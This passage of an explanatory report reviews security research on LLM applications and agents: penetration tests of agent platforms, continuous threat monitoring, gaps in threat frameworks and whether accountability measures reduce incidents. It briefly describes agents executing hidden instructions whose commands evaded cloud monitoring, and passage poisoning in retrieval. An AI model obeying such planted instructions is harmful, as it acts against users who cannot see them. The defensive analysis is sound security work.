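After the tests, the researchers asked the developers what security measures they had relied on. The assistant's developers had reasoned that users who asked for its help were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This made users responsible for a risk they couldn't manage, because they couldn't see the hidden instructions. The developers had also relied on the existing cloud security, which had worked for ordinary applications. Its monitoring raised no alarm because the commands came from a trusted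 internal service.

The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before using their agents for real work. That expectation is reasonable for an agent's instructions or its access to the customer's data, but it makes no sense for the containers, which only the platform's operator could isolate.

The testers themselves excluded customers who deliberately publish a harmful agent, because this doesn't involve a flaw in the platform. The exclusion is fair in a penetration test, but the company that runs the platform still needs someone to own the threat.

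Two systems are too few to show how common these faults are. The researchers also examined the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to see whether agents have become more secure since 2025. OpenClaw had several layers of defense, but by default its main session ran outside the sandbox, usually with all the user's privileges. Because OpenClaw is a different product, the comparison can't show whether the two companies closed their gaps. The researchers reported the flaws to those responsible, but the paper doesn't describe retesting either system.

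### Monitoring the running application

A penetration test can also go out of date with the next update. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies should expect attacks on these applications during normal operation and monitor for them continuously, as security teams already do on office computers. The paper lists 14 categories of threat and, for each, the routes an attack could take and the signals that might reveal it.

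One of their suggestions would suit the retailer's document search. The application would log the source of each passage the assistant retrieves, along with a hash of the passage's text. The team could then notice if someone had changed a passage, or if the same passage kept appearing before bad answers. This would give the application developer evidence about its own layer. The logs might also hold shoppers' messages, so the retailer would have to protect the logs as it protects the order database.

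In this position paper, Zhang and colleagues argue for monitoring and match signals to threats, but they don't measure how many attacks those signals would catch. They include tampering with a running model but exclude attacks during training and ordinary software flaws. Their 14 categories don't include stolen API credentials, which the application's logs wouldn't reveal anyway. Of the five threats in the retailer's table, this kind of monitoring might reveal altered files or the effects of poisoning.

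### Threats that nobody listed

The set test can find only threats that are already in T. For example, if the retailer's old map key began to work for Gemini, that threat would not be in U, because nobody had thought to put it in T. A team can add threats from published catalogues, but these have gaps too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI "thin" compared with its older catalogue of ordinary intrusions. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that NIST's risk framework is too general for day-to-day threat modeling and does not provide complete coverage even when combined with NIST's more technical list of attacks.

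A few researchers have tried to measure such gaps. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) compared 16 frameworks with a list of 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. They scored each framework from 1 to 3 on every threat and counted a 2 or more as coverage. The best framework, from OWASP, covered 126 of the threats (65.3%), so a company that relied on it alone would miss 67. All but five threats were covered by at least one framework. By this measure, comparing several frameworks is much safer than relying on the best one.

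The percentages for individual frameworks deserve more caution. The researchers had a generative AI model produce about 1,700 candidate threats, which a single certified professional reviewed in the first round. They then organised the results into 193 main threats. They instructed the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including in NIST's publications. That is a good way to find new threats, but it guarantees low scores for NIST because the list leaves out much of what NIST covers. According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category. That can't be right if one framework covers 65.3% overall, because its overall share can't exceed its share in its best category.

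In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan and colleagues looked for recommendations that could weaken security if a company followed them as written. Five researchers went line by line through NIST's risk framework, a UK toolkit on AI and data protection, and ALTAI, a European checklist for trustworthy AI. They recorded 136 concerns, and four industry experts checked a selection of them.

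The best-known result is that NIST's framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". The paper's formula counts a concern as unaddressed if the researchers rated it high or extremely high, so the figure is the share of the flaws they found that they considered serious, not a measure of the framework's coverage. A document that never mentioned poisoning and contained one minor flaw would score 0%, the best possible result.

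The reported figures are also inconsistent. The percentages work out to 54 serious concerns for NIST, 21 for ALTAI and 24 for the UK toolkit, but the text gives 49, 17 and 19. One table also swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI.

The specific concerns are more useful than the percentages. For example, Madhavan and colleagues found that NIST's framework has unclear procedures for taking a supplier's system out of service, so the supplier and the customer could each leave the job to the other. They acknowledge that the three documents were not meant mainly as security guides, although many companies use them that way.

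Neither study measures ownership. A framework covers a threat if it discusses the threat adequately, even if no company has accepted ownership of the threat. The retailer can use such lists to enlarge T, but it still has to find the owners itself.

### Whether any of this reduces incidents

None of these sources shows that companies with a gap-finding procedure have fewer incidents or smaller losses. The broadest review of the evidence is *LAAF* (Layered Accountability Architecture Framework), by Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026). It covers 122 studies of accountability in LLM applications, selected from 4,512 records, plus 12 regulatory documents and standards. It found that most of the mechanisms in this literature were "argued for rather than measured".

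Chaturvedi and colleagues built a four-layer framework from these studies, and they describe it as an unvalidated synthesis of the evidence. The layers cover where models and data come from, the application's logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. Clear roles, traceable records and continuous monitoring apply to all four. Their account of the law needs correcting because it treats the EU's high-risk duties as in force from August 2, 2026, but an amendment had postponed them six days earlier.

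They also observe that deployments routinely lack a named accountable party, a record of how an output was produced, and a defined way to put things right. These gaps overlap with those in the retailer's table. If they are right, such gaps are common, but that doesn't show that closing them prevents harm. The study of 480 incidents can't show this either, because it covers only incidents. To find out whether monitoring helps, researchers would also need to know how many companies without incidents had monitored their systems.

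A proper comparison would have to be large. If thieves steal keys from 2% of companies each year and the procedure halves that rate, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 companies that use the procedure and 2,300 that don't for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Companies that adopt the procedure might also report more incidents at first, simply because they have begun to look for them.

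Some controls the procedure leads to don't need a study of this kind. A hard cap limits a thief's spending by design, and a team can check in an afternoon that the provider enforces it. For the procedure as a whole, smaller outcomes are easier to measure, such as how long a team takes to revoke a key in an exercise. The number of threats in U is a poor measure of progress because a manager can empty U in one sitting by signing for every threat in it.
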